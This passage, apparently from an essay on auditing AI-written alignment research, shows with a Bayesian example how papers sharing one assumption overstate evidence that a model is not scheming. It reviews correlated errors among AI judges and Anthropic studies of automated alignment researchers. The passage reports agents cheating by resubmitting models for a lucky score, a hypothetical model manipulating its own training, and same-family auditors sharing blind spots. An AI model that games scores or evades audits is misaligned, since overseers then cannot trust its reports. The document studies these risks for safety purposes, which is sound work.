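The remaining reason is that many AI-written papers may share an error. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that the next model is not scheming, but that all assume the same theory of how AI agents behave. They give no figures, but a simple calculation shows how much the shared assumption matters.

Suppose the company starts with a 20% probability that its new model is scheming. Each of the ten papers reports a different test, and the model passed them all. A model that isn't scheming always passes. If the theory is right, a scheming model passes each test 30% of the time, independently of the others. If the theory is wrong, the tests cannot detect scheming, so a scheming model also passes them all. Experts think there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong. Every paper passes review, because each reports a sound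 experiment and states this 10% chance.

By Bayes' rule, the probability of scheming after the tests is

0.2 × P / (0.2 × P + 0.8)

where P is the probability that a scheming model would pass them all. For a single paper, P is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.37. Someone who treats the ten papers as independent would calculate 0.37¹⁰, or about 0.00005. But the theory is either right for all ten papers or wrong for all ten, so the correct value is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3¹⁰, or about 0.10.

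| Papers | Risk if treated as independent | Risk with the shared assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.5% | 8.5% |
| 2 | 3.3% | 4.3% |
| 5 | 0.17% | 2.5% |
| 10 | 0.0012% | 2.4% |

With ten papers, the company would estimate the risk at about 1 in 83,000, but the actual risk would be about 1 in 41, roughly 2,000 times higher. More papers based on the same theory could not bring the actual risk below 2.4%.

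Reviewing the papers one at a time cannot reveal this. Each paper has a 10% chance of resting on a false theory, whether all ten share one theory or each uses its own. If the ten theories are unrelated, the chance that at least one paper is wrong is 65%, but the chance that all ten are wrong is only 1 in 10 billion. If the papers share one theory, both probabilities are 10%. Even an exact flaw rate for single papers therefore does not determine how much the papers establish together.

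The company would do better to investigate the theory. If a separate study reduced the chance that the theory is wrong from 10% to 1%, the risk would fall to 0.25%. Dividing the ten tests equally between two unrelated theories, each with a 10% chance of being wrong, would have nearly the same effect. Auditors therefore need to see the papers as a set. They can list the assumptions behind each paper, work out how much of the evidence would be lost if each assumption were false, and spend the most time on the assumptions that support the most evidence.

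Bowkis and colleagues suggest using Bayesian belief networks, a tool from safety engineering that maps how claims depend on one another and attaches probabilities to those dependencies. A network can include only dependencies that someone has noticed, and some are hard to notice because a group of papers can be dependent even when no two of them are correlated. Dependencies can also appear suddenly. If a new model learned to manipulate its own training, the conclusions of every paper that had set this possibility aside would fail together.

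They also propose having an agent condense a large body of research into a few new outputs that people could read. The agent's score would depend on how well another agent could predict the original conclusions from the condensed version. People would have less to read, but an error shared by the original papers would probably survive, because the score rewards reproducing the papers' conclusions whether or not those conclusions are true.

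### Measured overlap in AI errors

AI systems make many of the same errors on short questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. More accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong, even after accounting for whether they had the same developer.

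The overlap also limits what a panel of AI reviewers can add to an audit. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had ten AI judges, built from five small open models, pick the better of two responses. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.21, so by the design-effect formula used earlier for claims within a report, the ten judges were as informative as about 3.5 independent ones. Three leading models from different companies were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which made them as informative as 1.4 independent judges. All three made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent.

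When Hossain and colleagues adjusted for question difficulty, as measured by the weaker models, the correlation between leading models barely changed on one dataset and fell only slightly on the other. The adjustment matters because models could fail together on hard questions without any deeper similarity.

Adding five weaker judges to six leading models made the panel more diverse, and the eleven together were worth 3.8 independent judges. Their majority vote was still less accurate than that of the three leading models from different companies (91.5% versus 93.3%). Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted labels to find the judges' shared mistakes, and expert verdicts from an audit could serve as those labels.

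*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports that four models from different families were unanimously wrong on 6 of 198 science questions. It excludes two of these cases and traces the other four to shared conventions or rules of thumb. In one of those four, all the models gave an energy per mole when the answer key gave it per gram. The panel was never unanimously wrong on 530 mathematics problems.

None of these experiments measured how often human researchers share errors. They support the claim that AI outputs are correlated, but not the claim that AI-written research is more correlated than human research.

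### Research that people know how to evaluate

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith (2025) is more hopeful because he thinks people already know how to evaluate much of this research. He divides research into three kinds by how people judge it. Some work has a clear numerical target, such as a benchmark score. "Normal science", like biology or physics, also requires judgments about whether an experiment was well designed and what its results mean, but new experiments and mathematics constrain those judgments. Conceptual research, such as philosophy or long-range forecasting, can't be tested this way when it has to be evaluated, so people can only think and argue about it.

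Carlsmith considers humans' record good in normal science and weak in conceptual research. He counts much of alignment research as normal science, and notes that it has an advantage over biology because researchers can examine a model's internals and repeat experiments at computer speed.

He also distinguishes evaluating an output from evaluating the process that produced it. A detective may believe a suspect's detailed, consistent alibi partly because the suspect seems incapable of inventing one so good. The same alibi from a superintelligence would be much weaker evidence. An expert audit evaluates outputs, so how much evidence a clean result provides depends on what the company knows about the generator. To learn more about the generator, researchers can train it on problems they can check, test it on harder problems they can also check, and use the results to predict how it will do on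 problems they can't check.

Carlsmith agrees with much of the institute's argument. He is most worried about conceptual work, and he accepts that combining varied evidence into a risk assessment is partly conceptual. But he is cautiously optimistic that developers can build an AI as good as the best human alignment researchers without major conceptual advances that nobody can test, and that such an AI could then help with the rest. Bowkis and colleagues reply in effect that even routine experiments involve many conceptual judgments. Who is right depends on how many of those judgments the final assessment relies on, and whether people can make them reliably. In the example of the ten papers, even if every experiment were excellent normal science, nearly all of the remaining 2.4% risk would come from doubt about the theory.

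Leike is also optimistic, and suggests having models replicate their most interesting results many times. Replication is a good way to catch chance findings and faulty code, but it would not reduce the 2.4% unless some replications did not rely on the shared theory. Leike reports that Anthropic's team made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, although it devoted much of its 2025 oversight research to them.

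### Testing outcomes at Anthropic

For some research, a company can test whether a method works instead of asking experts to judge the paper. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports an early experiment in which nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for better ways to train a strong model with a weaker one as its teacher. The score was the share of the performance gap between the two models that the strong one recovered. Two human researchers reached 0.23 in seven days, and the AI researchers reached 0.97 after five more days.

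Tests outside the original setting were less favorable. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, while the second-best method made coding performance worse. When Anthropic tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, it found no statistically significant improvement.

A larger study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), used teams of five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception, sycophancy and reward hacking. Each agent proposed a training method, described it in a short paper before seeing any results, and trained a model for about 30 minutes. A separate program scored the model on three to five benchmarks. The best methods closed between 26% (sycophancy) and 96% (reward hacking) of the gap to a perfect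 score.

The researchers then tested whether the gains held on a benchmark the agents had never seen, on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and in Petri, a behavioral audit in which an AI auditor invents conversations to provoke the unwanted behavior. On the unseen benchmark, the top-scoring method beat the untrained model for all ten failures. If the methods had no effect there and each comparison were an independent coin toss, this would happen about once in 1,000 times. The Petri audits also showed improvements in almost every case.

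These tests can replace expert reading because the claim is that a training program changes a model's behavior, and measuring the trained model tests that claim directly. The method could work even if the explanation in the agent's paper is wrong, and a persuasive paper can't raise the score. Reviewing each of the study's 1,601 methods for four hours would have taken about 6,400 hours and produced weaker evidence.

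Experts are also not especially good at predicting which methods will work. Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, covering seven of the failures. For three of the seven, no human idea both scored above zero and preserved the model's general abilities. The scoring was strict, since a method got zero unless it improved every benchmark, and the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results.

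Outcome tests need many of the same safeguards as expert audits. Chen and colleagues used the unseen benchmark to choose which leading methods to test further. Petri played no part in that choice, so they treat it as the final test. They also looked for cheating and confirmed it in 39 of the 1,601 cases. In 26 of these, the agent had resubmitted the same model to try for a higher score by chance.

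Some of the tests were less independent than others. The unseen benchmark for power seeking used different games from the same collection that the agents had optimized against. Claude Sonnet 4.6 served as both auditor and judge in Petri, so it may share blind spots with the Claude agents whose methods it tested. In a later experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to a Petri score of 65%, close to the released model's 72%. But the agents had optimized the Petri score, so it was not a held-out check in that experiment.

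The study also contains a real case of methods that each passed a check but probably shared a harmful side effect. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that significantly reduced one of three general abilities. All ten winning methods passed, but the score for following instructions dropped with every one, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. No single drop was statistically significant, because the check could reliably rule out only drops larger than about 11 to 13 points. Ten drops out of ten are hard to attribute to chance, although the results are not fully independent because some failures shared a starting model.

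The agents' ideas were similar too. For sycophancy, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and for power seeking, 95% used preference data. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the dominant literature on each failure, which could influence human researchers in the same way.

### What outcome tests leave to judgment

A better score on a deception benchmark does not mean that a model is honest. Someone still has to judge whether the benchmark measures the right thing, whether the improvement will persist through further training, and whether the list of ten failures omits a more dangerous one. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmarks are only proxies, and that agents have nothing to optimize when a failure has no benchmark.

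Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, groups benchmark design with conceptual research, even though the same people often design a benchmark and run experiments on it. frmsaul (2026), in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, wants AI to take over tasks with numerical scores, but expects people to keep deciding which scores are worth raising. One question the essay describes as hard to turn into a score is whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models.

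The most direct test of that question would be to release a smarter model and see what happens. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note by a member of the AI Security Institute's alignment team, describes a trade-off between direct tests and safe ones. A drug trial in patients is more informative than an experiment in a petri dish, but the patients may die if the drug fails. A developer can test a trading system with virtual money and then with real money, accepting some losses. There is no comparably safe way to test whether a superintelligence is aligned, so the final step from proxy tests to the real case depends on an argument.

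A company auditing alignment research should therefore use its experts differently for different claims. When a paper claims that a method changes measurable behavior, experts can check that the test was isolated from the agents and that nobody used it to choose methods. They can then spend most of their time on what the results imply about untested situations.

### Testing the audit itself

Researchers could measure how well experts judge such arguments by using questions whose answers are already known. Bowkis and colleagues propose giving agents notes, code and other records from completed research projects and having them continue the work. Each project must have finished after the agents' training data ends, so that the agents can't recall the result. To test an audit, the company could then ask reviewers who also don't know the result to judge the agents' conclusions, and count how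 many wrong ones they approve.

Carlsmith suggests a similar test in which physicists who aren't string theorists use AI to reproduce string theory results that developers have held out of its training data. Suitable projects are limited because each new generation of models has learned about more of them. Questions that researchers settle quickly tend to have good experimental feedback, so reviewers may do worse on questions that stay open for decades.

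Another approach uses tasks that specialists can judge but other reviewers can't. Specialists first establish which arguments are flawed, and reviewers from neighboring fields then audit the same arguments. The company can then measure how many of the flawed arguments the reviewers catch, and whether more time, an AI critique or a debate between two AI systems helps them catch more. The reviewers stand in for experts facing research beyond their understanding. However, the gap between the specialists and the reviewers may be much smaller than the gap between a future AI and human experts, and the specialists could also be wrong about which arguments are flawed.

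Neither test covers shared assumptions unless the reviewers judge a whole body of work. For reviews of that kind, Bowkis and colleagues propose that one team prompt an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers while another team tries to find them with AI assistance. A company could build sets of ten papers that all depend on one false assumption. Some reviewers would each read a single paper, and others would read a complete set and estimate the combined risk. Comparing the two groups would show how much reviewing the whole set adds.

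This would be expensive, since each set counts as only one test of whether reviewers find the assumption. At four hours per paper and $150 an hour, one group would need 2,000 hours to review 50 sets, at a cost of $300,000. That is ten times the cost of reviewing 50 separate papers with planted errors. A cheaper exercise would test only how well reviewers combine evidence. They would estimate the probability that several related events all happen, such as a group of forecasts failing together, and the company would compare their estimates with what happened. Reviewers who treat related events as independent would give far too little probability to joint failures. The exercise would not test whether reviewers can spot a hidden dependency in a set of research papers, because the company would tell them from the start which events to consider together.
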